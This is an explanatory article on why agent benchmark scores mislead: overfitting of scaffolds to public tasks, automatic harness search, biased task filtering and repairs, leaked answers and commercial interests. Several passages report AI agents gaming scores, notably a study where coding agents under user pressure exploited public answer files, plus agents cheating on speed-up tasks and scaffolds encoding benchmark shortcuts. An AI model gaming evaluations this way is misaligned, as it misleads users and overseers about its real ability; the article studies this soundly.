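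Some providers also received far more data from users' questions and votes than others. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. The researchers also trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

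Training on extra Arena data may make a model better at answering new Arena questions. New votes would then confirm the gain, so it wouldn't be adaptive overfitting. The problem would instead be a mismatch between what Arena's voters like and what other users need.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Several worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of their models to users less often than proprietary ones. They asked the organisers to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, for example to three.

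LMArena responded in a blog post, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said it had had rules for pre-release testing since March 2024 and would now state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. It also promised to mark retired models clearly. It had been listing privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. It argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

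New votes reduce the effect of early luck on a variant's rating. If a provider chose a variant based on 2,000 votes and it then received 18,000 more, only a tenth of the initial error would remain, though the first published rating would still contain nearly all of it. A benchmark with fixed tasks has no such correction, because rerunning the same agent removes only the luck that varies from run to run.

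### Few tasks, visible tasks and strong incentives

Most of the results showing little overfitting come from tests with thousands of items. Agent benchmarks look more like the Kaggle competitions that did show overfitting. Among these, a public test of 90 items is about the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 4,000 recordings from seven people resemble a benchmark in which a few contributors wrote most of the tasks.

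Agent developers make fewer submissions because each run is expensive, but this doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. With 100 submissions instead of 35,000, chance is expected to inflate the best score by about 2.5 standard errors instead of 4.2, but with 89 test items instead of 10,000, each standard error is almost 11 times as large. The older studies therefore give some reason to trust large differences between agents, but very little reason to trust a lead of two or three points.

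ImageNet remained a useful benchmark even though most researchers tuned their classifiers on its validation images, whose labels were public. They trained the classifiers on a fixed set of other images with standard methods, which left little room to tailor a classifier to any one test image. Recht and colleagues suggest that the resulting narrow range of models may have prevented overfitting. Scaffold developers have no such limit, since they can read a failed task and add an instruction that fixes the failure.

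Incentives also differ. In their ordinary runs, Bertran and colleagues prompted explorers to try a range of approaches and did not let them open the validation data. A company competing for first place on a public agent benchmark can read every task and has a commercial reason to raise its score, so its position is closer to that of the explorers that overfitted.

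## How developers and automatic search fit agents to public tasks

Most agent developers repeatedly run their agent on the public tasks, read the logs of the failed runs, and change something, such as the prompt, tools, retry rule or training data. They usually keep a change if the score goes up. Some of these changes make the agent better at a whole kind of work, while others help only on the tasks in the benchmark.

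Retries can raise an agent's score without fitting it closely to particular tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 89.6% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval with one attempt at each. When they let it retry up to four times if its program failed the examples in the problem description, with more randomness in later attempts, it solved 93.2%. The best of the elaborate agents they tested solved 93.3% and cost more than twice as much. The gain from retries should carry over only to other work that comes with examples to check against.

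Changes to control code and prompts can fit an agent more closely to public tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) applied several automatic methods to the same agent, using some hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues' system, made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls, which should help with almost any terminal task. GEPA instead expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103 by adding named lessons about individual tasks.

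The researchers then added new tasks. On the combined set, the Meta-Harness agent scored 68.2%, the original agent 56.8% and the GEPA agent 54.5%. These percentages imply 22 tasks with two runs each, so the GEPA agent succeeded on just one fewer run than the original. The researchers work for RELAI, whose own method ranked first. The text of the prompts is better evidence of overfitting here than the scores.

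The narrowest changes are rules for a single website. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. In 2024 the agent STeP led the benchmark's leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, to open a user's profile on Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This rule fails if the site changes the format of its addresses. Even if each rule fails only 1% of the time, about one in three jobs that need 40 rules will fail.

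Developers can also train the model on practice tasks that resemble the ones it failed. Outsiders can find a rule about Reddit in a prompt, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way.

### Holdouts that match the claim

STeP's developers wanted to automate a fixed list of known tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that the agent's design makes sense for that purpose. The score is misleading only if readers take it to measure how well the agent can use the web. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose that the more general the claim, the more the holdout should differ from the public tasks. They checked 17 benchmarks against this rule.

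| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, in fixed conditions | New examples from the same source | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task, as conditions change | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web use | New kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | New domains | 0 of 2 |

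Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no holdout. Mind2Web, which tests web use, came closest to meeting the rule for a whole domain because it held out entire categories of websites.

Measured improvement can depend on the type of holdout. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The agents could check their work on flights from 2006. The programs improved on a million hidden flights from the same year, but only a third of that improvement carried over to flights from 2007. The 2006 holdout was enough to confirm improvement for that year, but it overstated how useful the programs would be a year later.

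Some organisers have since become stricter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page describes a benchmark of small game worlds with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments. Its organiser, ARC Prize, says scores on the public environments are not a valid measure of progress because developers can tune systems to them. Noqta reports that when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold built for particular public environments, the model scored 97.1% on one environment and 0% on another.

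ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year and tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. It treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that developers have begun to overfit the semi-private tasks too.

Researchers working on automatic scaffold search have also changed their practice. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports results only on held-out tasks and adds five benchmarks that were not used in the first stage of the search. It cites five earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks or benchmarks. However, Terminal-Bench still publishes its tasks and graders.

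### Search by machine

In automatic scaffold search, a program runs the edit-and-test loop instead of a developer. One model, the *proposer*, reads the scores and logs and edits the scaffold. Another model attempts the tasks with the new scaffold, and the program keeps the version that scores best.

These searches use a lot of feedback. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), two existing search methods each used about 2,800 task runs on the agent benchmark GAIA2, and a third method used about 1,000. The proposer can respond to the result of every run, so it may adapt to thousands of observations, even though 2,800 runs on a benchmark with 89 tasks would be enough for only 31 scores on the full benchmark.

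Many early studies of automatic search reported a scaffold's score on the same benchmark used to find it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold search with running the original agent several times, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models and a budget of five rounds. When the search had no access to test results, the new scaffolds averaged 67.4%, slightly below the original scaffold's 68.2%. Running the original agent five times and letting the model choose its best attempt gave 72.3%.

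When the search had access to test results, the new scaffolds averaged 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and using the benchmark's own tests to choose the best one gave 82.0%, but users usually can't choose this way in real work. The scaffolds found by the search also generalised poorly to tasks outside it.

Search helped with long games. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80%. Fitting a scaffold to one game isn't overfitting if the aim is to play that game well.

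### Scaffolds tested on other benchmarks

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements carry over from one coding benchmark to another. They used four search methods, including their own, also called TransHarness, to improve the same agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They then ran each resulting agent three times on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. The table compares each new agent's DeepSWE results with the original agent's.

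| Search method | Gained from tasks the original failed | Lost on tasks the original solved | Net change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | | | | 73.2% |
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 points | 16.8 points | −4.1 points | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 points | 13.0 points | +0.3 points | 73.5% |
| RRSI | 11.5 points | 11.2 points | +0.3 points | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 13.0 points | 9.7 points | +3.2 points | 76.4% |

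Meta-Harness had raised the score on the 100 tasks used for the search. On DeepSWE, it fixed about as many failures as the other methods but broke more of what already worked. If the original agent solves a share *p* of the tasks, and a change fixes a share *r* of its failures and breaks a share *q* of its successes, the net change is

(1 − p)·r − p·q.

The original agent succeeds on 73.2% of tasks (*p*), so the change helps only if the share of successes it breaks (*q*) is less than about 0.37 times the share of failures it fixes (*r*). Meta-Harness fixed 47% of failures, which put the limit at about 17% of successes, but it broke 23%. TransHarness broke 13%. The limit is stricter for better original agents because they have fewer failures to fix and more successes to break.

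Chance affects these results too. If the original agent ran again unchanged, it would also solve some tasks it had failed and fail some it had solved. The standard error of each net change is at least 2.5 points, so neither the loss from Meta-Harness nor the gain from TransHarness is conclusive. A wider test provides better evidence for TransHarness. It covered three models, two scaffolds for each and two target benchmarks, and the score rose in all twelve combinations, by 1.1 to 7.9 points.

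The number of tasks used for the search also seemed to matter. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points after a search on 25 tasks and by 2.4 points after a search on 50. It raised the score by 1.2 points with 75 tasks and by 3.2 points with 100. We would expect this if small task sets are easier to overfit.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI report stronger evidence of transfer in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. Each version of the agent receives a public score while it works on a task. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it also improves a private score, based on data withheld from the agent.

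In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. Across three such searches, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had higher public scores than the current best. A search that relied on public scores could have kept those rewrites.

Private scores also become less reliable when a search uses them to choose among 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. The last column shows the company's own agent, which people had developed over two years.

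| Benchmark | Original agent | After five rewrites | After seven rewrites | Company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests, points) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (research code, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

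The rewritten agents beat the original on all four. The weather result is notable because the search included no weather forecasting, but it rests on one task with three runs. The last two rewrites raised the private score again, but brought a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench. On separate tasks about speeding up code, the agent also cheated less. The share of cases in which the code crashed or lost most of its measured speed-up in real use fell from 55% to 32%.

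One of the changes shows why gains like these can transfer. The original agent put its entire history into many of its prompts, while the final version used a short summary. By the end of a run, the summary made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts let an agent with a fixed budget make more attempts on almost any task.

Some of the improvement also carried over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, the final agent scored 1,858 with the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash. The original agent scored 1,796 with the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold did not clearly change Fable 5's performance.

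A search can also fit a scaffold to the model used during the search. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes a scaffold that sent the model all its earlier notes at every turn. This worked with the search model, which wrote short notes. With a wordier model, the notes took up too much space, and the agent returned nothing on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks, depending on the model's effort setting. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested learned scaffolds on six outside benchmarks and describes the result as "positive but selective transfer".

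### Agents under pressure to raise a score

An AI agent that does the development work may raise the score in ways its user doesn't want. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 coding agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. Each task came with training data and a public evaluation file that included the correct answers, while a private evaluation set stayed hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported only the latest public score and asked for a better one.

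In 403 of the 1,326 runs, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut to a higher score. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. In a smaller pilot, all ten runs reached 100% on the public data, while accuracy on the private data stayed near 81%.

Stronger agents exploited the public data more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between ability and exploitation rate after five rounds. When users applied more pressure, agents also began exploiting the data earlier, at about round 4 on average instead of round 20. Explicitly telling agents in the prompt not to exploit the data cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. This is a simple remedy for developers who want a working product, but it won't stop those who care only about the score.

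Most of these cases are contamination. But in about a tenth of the exploitative rounds, the agent tuned its settings on the public evaluation data, which is closer to ordinary overfitting.

### Selection that outsiders can't count

Run-to-run variation makes it easy to keep a bad change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight task. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. With three runs of each, the worse of any two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

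Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that ran six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A set-up's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run someone chose to report. It would take about nine runs to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a developer who publishes only the best of five runs would overstate the average score by about 1.7 points. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many runs there were.

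Kapoor and colleagues found several published scores on HumanEval that were higher than any of their five reruns. The agent LATS had a published score of 94.4%, but it averaged 88.0% in the reruns and never exceeded 91.5%. Picking a lucky run could explain part of the difference. Another part, about 3 points, arose because the developers had checked some answers against only some of the tests.

Choosing the best of several attempts is legitimate if users could make the same choice. In the flight experiment, picking the best of three programs by evaluation score, after removing any that broke the data rules, improved results on the hidden flights. Removing them was important because only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, but those ten included the seven with the highest scores.

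Companies also rarely publish enough detail about their scaffolds. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the benchmark tables that four companies published alongside new models in September 2026. Anthropic and Google listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic listed the same model at 26.9% and Meta at 50.3%. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark versions, scaffolds, budgets or scoring rules.

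Marie also points out that a company may try many configurations for its new model and then compare the results with old or rounded scores for its rivals. The rivals' scores may then be too low and its own too high. Since companies don't say how many configurations they tried, outsiders don't know what *k* to use in any guarantee.

### When tuning teaches a real skill

Tuning an agent to a benchmark can improve the agent as well as its score, because failed tasks can reveal faults that would also cause trouble elsewhere, such as not recognizing when a command has finished. But the score on the public tasks would also rise if the developer had only overfitted the agent to them, so we need other evidence to tell the two apart.

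A real skill should survive new tasks and small changes to old ones, such as a website with different addresses. An improved scaffold should also beat the original when both have the same computing budget. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, turned part of this into a measurement. They take a scaffold found by automatic search and compare it with two controls. One is the original scaffold with as much computing power as the new one uses. The other is the new scaffold with any shortcuts they can find switched off. The total gain then splits into three parts:

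- **Shortcuts:** the new scaffold's score minus its score with the shortcuts off.
- **Extra computing power:** the original scaffold's score with the larger budget minus its score with the normal budget.
- **Remainder:** the new scaffold's score with the shortcuts off minus the original's score with the larger budget.

One search raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 27 points. About 6 of those points came from shortcuts and another 6 from extra computing power, leaving 15 that might be real improvement. Across 21 searches with statistically significant gains, shortcuts explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing power 14%.

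Some of these shortcuts would pass an ordinary holdout test. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included the option "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", which was always the right answer. All three search methods found this pattern and built it into their scaffolds. The held-out questions had the same flaw, and one agent correctly answered all 53 that included this option but only 31% of the rest. New questions written in the same way would share the flaw, so they would not expose the problem.

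Holding out whole types of task can also fail. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and Kapoor and colleagues had suggested keeping some of its six task types for testing. Ding and colleagues did this, but the new scaffolds, written by Claude Opus 4.8, still scored almost perfectly on the held-out tasks. Two of them never called a language model, and one of those two used a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for each chore. Claude Opus 4.8 probably already knew the benchmark from its training, and hiding tasks from the search doesn't prevent this kind of contamination.

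The gains on SWE-bench Verified looked more genuine. In five searches with significant gains there, the remainder made up 54% to 100% of the improvement. In two of them, the remainder was 100%, but the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. An inspection for shortcuts will miss a change that a search kept because of a few lucky runs, since the change leaves no suspicious rule in the code.

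Choosing the final scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks raised the average held-out score on SWE-bench Verified by 8.5 points, but across all four benchmarks it lowered the held-out score in 6 of 16 cases.

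## How contributed tasks and later repairs bias a benchmark

Changes to a benchmark's tasks can bias its results, as can developers tuning their agents to it. Contributors drop tasks that current models solve, and maintainers repair a task when an agent's result on it looks wrong. Both practices can favour one agent over another even if no developer has tuned anything. Hiding the test set doesn't remove this bias if its tasks were selected in the same way.

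### Keeping the tasks that current models fail

A benchmark can't rank the best agents if they all solve nearly every task, so organisers ask for tasks that current models fail. In March 2026 Terminal-Bench called for contributions to version 3.0, aiming for 100 tasks, of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter filter for 2,500 academic questions. Several leading models tried each question first, and human reviewers saw it only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

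Suppose models A and B are equally able. Each solves half of 1,000 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the tasks that A finds hard are unrelated to those that B finds hard. An organiser runs A once on every task and keeps the tasks that A fails. On average, that leaves 450 of A's hard tasks and 50 of its easy ones. When both models run on these 500 tasks, A should solve 45 of the hard tasks and 45 of the easy ones, a score of 18%. B should still score 50%, because A's failures are unrelated to B's.

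Model A failed all 500 of these tasks during filtering, so its score seems to rise by 18 points although the model has not changed. Phan and colleagues saw a similar effect when models scored above zero on their finished exam. They attribute these scores to random variation in the models' answers and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. An organiser could reduce this apparent rise by running A three times and keeping only the tasks it fails every time, but A would then score 10% and B 50%, making the comparison even less fair.

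The gap shrinks as more of the same tasks are hard for both models. If 80% of A's hard tasks are also hard for B, B scores 31% on the filtered set instead of 50%. If the hard tasks are identical, both models score 18%.

Filtering against several models shifts the bias to comparisons with later models. If the organiser keeps only tasks that both A and B fail, each scores 18%, while an equally able newcomer with unrelated weaknesses scores 50%. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the filter for Humanity's Last Exam penalises the five models used in it and gives any new model an artificial advantage. Progress from one generation of models to the next would then look faster than it is.

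Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models in turn to remove the questions it found easy from four datasets. Stronger filter models produced harder tests for almost every model. On one dataset with three possible answers per question, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered the questions. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter model. Nearly every model ranked lower on questions it had filtered itself, often by several places. Some of these changes were probably noise, because filtering had squeezed the scores into a narrow range.

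A gap between two agents can widen on a harder benchmark because the tasks are better or because of how they were selected. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0, and takes this as a sign that the new tasks discriminate better between strong models. Removing tasks mainly because Opus 4.8 solved them would also widen the gap.

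A filter that removes flawed questions has the same limit. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. It showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders, and removed each question where the model picked the right answer at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, without seeing the questions themselves, Haiku chose correctly 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 chose correctly 52% of the time.

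### Tasks that are hard because they are broken

No agent can pass a task if the grader rejects every solution, so a filter that keeps the tasks a model fails also keeps these broken ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed tasks are broken and the filter model fails 40% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all 50 broken tasks and 380 sound ones, which raises the broken share from 5% to 12%. If a better model fails only 10% of the sound tasks, the broken share rises to 34%. Reviewers therefore have to check tasks more carefully as models improve.

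*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the records from the making of Terminal-Bench 3.0. Agents had attempted 639 tasks, 125 of which no agent had passed honestly.

| What the records showed for the 125 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The contributor's solution passed, and no disqualifying fault appeared | 78 |
| The contributor's own solution failed | 14 |
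| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by cheating the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

On one of these tasks, all 18 attempts had ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent did any real work. The 78 tasks that looked sound may still be flawed. The contributor's solution had run only once on 53 of them, and a single pass doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions.

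Reviewers did catch many faults. Of 555 rejected submissions, the largest group failed because they were too easy, with agents passing 64% of runs on average. Agents passed only 17% of runs on tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous, so a pass rate can't distinguish an unclear task from a difficult one. (An AI judge assigned the reasons for rejection from the review threads, in a single pass.)

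Some contributors create the ambiguity themselves. Drawing on experience as a senior reviewer for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) reports in *Good Benchmarks* that many contributors start with an instruction that works and remove words until the agents fail. Some tasks then go from very hard to very easy when somebody fixes a bug. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information to the instruction and running the agents again. If the task becomes easy, it was testing whether the agent knew one missing fact.

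Contributors can also fit tasks to their reviewers. A contributor who uses an AI system to answer every objection from an AI reviewer may produce a task that meets every formal requirement but doesn't resemble real work. Phang and colleagues found a related problem with automatic filters, which tended to select questions on which people disagreed about the correct answer.

### Related tasks and the effective number of tasks

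Tasks by the same contributor often share software, file formats and habits of grading, so their results are related. The *effective number of tasks* is how many independent tasks would give the same precision. For groups of *m* tasks with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

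If 20 contributors write five tasks each and results on tasks by the same contributor have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks provide as much information as about 45 independent ones (100/2.2). At a score of 50%, this raises the standard error from 5.0 to 7.4 points.

Asking the same people for more tasks helps little. If the 20 contributors write ten tasks each, the effective number of tasks rises only to 54, and it can never exceed 20/0.3, or 67. Adding another 20 contributors with five tasks each would raise it to 91.

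An uneven split lowers the effective number further, because *m* is then the average group size counted task by task, which gives large groups more weight. If one contributor writes 40 of 100 tasks and 60 others write one each, *m* is 16.6 and the effective number is only 18. Recognition by volume encourages such a split. Terminal-Bench lists contributors to version 3.0 by number of accepted tasks. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, along with co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question.

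*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) shows how much precision a real benchmark can lose when its questions are correlated. Its questions about industrial maintenance come in groups of about 45, each built from a single rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a group was 0.90, so the benchmark carries as much information as about 130 independent questions. At a score of 75%, the 95% margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were independent, and the test can't separate the three leading models.

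That correlation is unusually high because the questions are variants of each other. Contributors to Terminal-Bench choose their own topics, and Bercovich recalls that most early contributors wrote only one or two tasks. If each person wrote two tasks with a correlation of 0.3, the 74 tasks of version 3.0 would still be equivalent to about 57 independent tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the dependence within groups from the results. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations of small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable margins of error, and that only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups was reliable at every sample size.

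Related tasks also make adaptive overfitting easier. If a developer adds one line to a prompt to handle a contributor's unusual file format, the score may rise on all of that contributor's tasks at once.

### Repairs that follow surprising results

Many benchmarks need repair. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task design, grading and score reporting, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task design, seven with grading, and all ten had gaps in reporting. These faults could overstate or understate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

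An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, and the grader counts doing nothing as a correct refusal. On SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

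The checklist advises maintainers to inspect outliers in pilot runs, such as an easy task that every agent fails. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it finds only those that make a result look wrong. The resulting repairs can introduce two kinds of bias.

One bias arises from repairs because failures attract more attention than successes. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of tasks like those in a 500-task benchmark, but the graders for 25 tasks reject every submission and the graders for another 25 accept every submission. The agent scores 59%, because the two kinds of fault nearly cancel out. If maintainers investigate only failures, they repair the 25 strict graders and leave the 25 lenient ones. The agent's score then rises to 62%, which is further from the true 60%.

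Repairs can also bias a benchmark, depending on which agents' failures the maintainers read. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects valid solutions from agent A on 20 of the 500 tasks and from agent B on 20 others. If the maintainers have only A's logs, they repair only A's 20 tasks, and A gains a 4-point lead over B even though the two agents are equally good.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a repair rule of this kind in a study of statistics exams. The researchers checked an answer key by hand only if at most one model had agreed with it. They corrected two wrong keys. They would have missed a wrong key if several models had made the same mistake as its author.

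In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed two of the 74 tasks because models refused them, which raises those models' scores by up to 2.7 points. The team also chose time limits so that leading models would rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make the test conditions depend on which models the team ran.

Repairs can change scores substantially. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, confirming 668, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer was wrong.

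It is hard to tell how much of that rise reflects better questions. Leading models attempted each question eight times to help reviewers find errors, and some of the corrections also came from models. Experts made the final decisions, but reviewers were more likely to recheck a question when the models' answers differed from the answer key than when they matched a wrong key.

Other reviews depend less on the results of ranked agents. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close reading of 99 physics questions from the same exam found 16 whose reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Another question, about metal fatigue, assumed a limit of 10 million cycles, although 1 million is equally standard.

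In *Veritas* (2026), an AI auditor reads the grader's code and looks for solutions that the grader would judge wrongly. A second AI agent tries to refute each finding, and the researchers then run the surviving examples through the real grader. On one set of 82 tasks, these runs confirmed 36 findings and refuted two. Another 31 were inconclusive because the benchmark's own reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' set-up.

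### Faults that produce believable scores

Maintainers who look for faults only after a strange result will miss those that produce plausible results. Readers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could easily have attributed the general scaffold's 13-point deficit on airline tasks to its generality, until Liu's audit in November 2026 traced the deficit to ungraded runs.

When Liu graded the missing runs, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the airline's database. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database alone. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of leniency, so correcting the missing grades made the score depend more on lenient tasks. On tasks that did require a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change.

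Separately, 68% of 2,334 saved records listed the grader's own test actions among the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct solution. Anyone who used these records to study or train agents would have been relying partly on the grader's actions.

Repairing a grader can also reorder a leaderboard. Maintainers often re-grade saved runs after a repair because rerunning every agent is expensive. Liu examined three such cases on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

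| Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the grader | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
| Telecom | The software misread four files of saved runs | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with no error message |

The banking corrections made the grader more accurate, but a reader comparing old and new scores would mistake the repair for a change in the model. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to prevent this. A change in the first number means agents have to run again, and a change in the second means saved runs need regrading.

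### Answers on the open web

Community-built benchmarks also make public much of what an agent would need to cheat. Contributors post their reference solutions and discuss with reviewers why agents fail. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 team lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to look for solutions, and it calls this instruction surprisingly effective. The team still removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

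Anthropic's corrections to two BrowseComp scores show how such leaks can affect results. BrowseComp has more than 1,200 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 cases in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 answers, of which five remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

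These errors are small, and they come from contamination rather than adaptive overfitting. The size of each correction also depended on the rule for handling flagged answers. For single agents, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without another attempt, and it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

### Contributors with a commercial interest

Some organisations that build benchmarks also sell to the companies whose models they test. Scale AI and Snorkel AI, for example, both sell data for training and evaluating AI models. Scale AI describes itself as one of the largest contributors to Terminal-Bench 3.0, and its staff helped organise Humanity's Last Exam. Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026) says the company helped design the quality checks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, tested and corrected tasks across the benchmark, and wrote some of them.

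Model developers also fund and work on benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored Terminal-Bench 3.0 and helped pay for the leaderboard runs of version 4.0, and both have models on the leaderboard. The team behind HLE-Verified works at Alibaba, and some of its members belong to the group that develops the Qwen models.

All these interests are public, and none of them is evidence that anyone changed a task to help a customer or sponsor. Wohnig and colleagues, who propose a rival platform called PeerBench, warn that benchmark and model developers could collude, but they document no case of it. Bias could also arise without bad intent if a company uses the same staff and methods to write benchmark tasks and training tasks, because agents trained on its data may then do better on its part of the benchmark. Commercial demand may also affect task quality. In an earlier guide to writing tasks, Bercovich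 (2026) says that the growing market for evaluation environments pressures authors to deliver tasks quickly, often without searching thoroughly for ways to cheat the grader.

### What open contribution adds

A small closed team would avoid some of these problems but would struggle to match the range of tasks in community-built benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 subjects. More than 100 contributors and reviewers worked on Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose tasks include producing database snapshots, chip designs, formal proofs, musical scores and engineering drawings.

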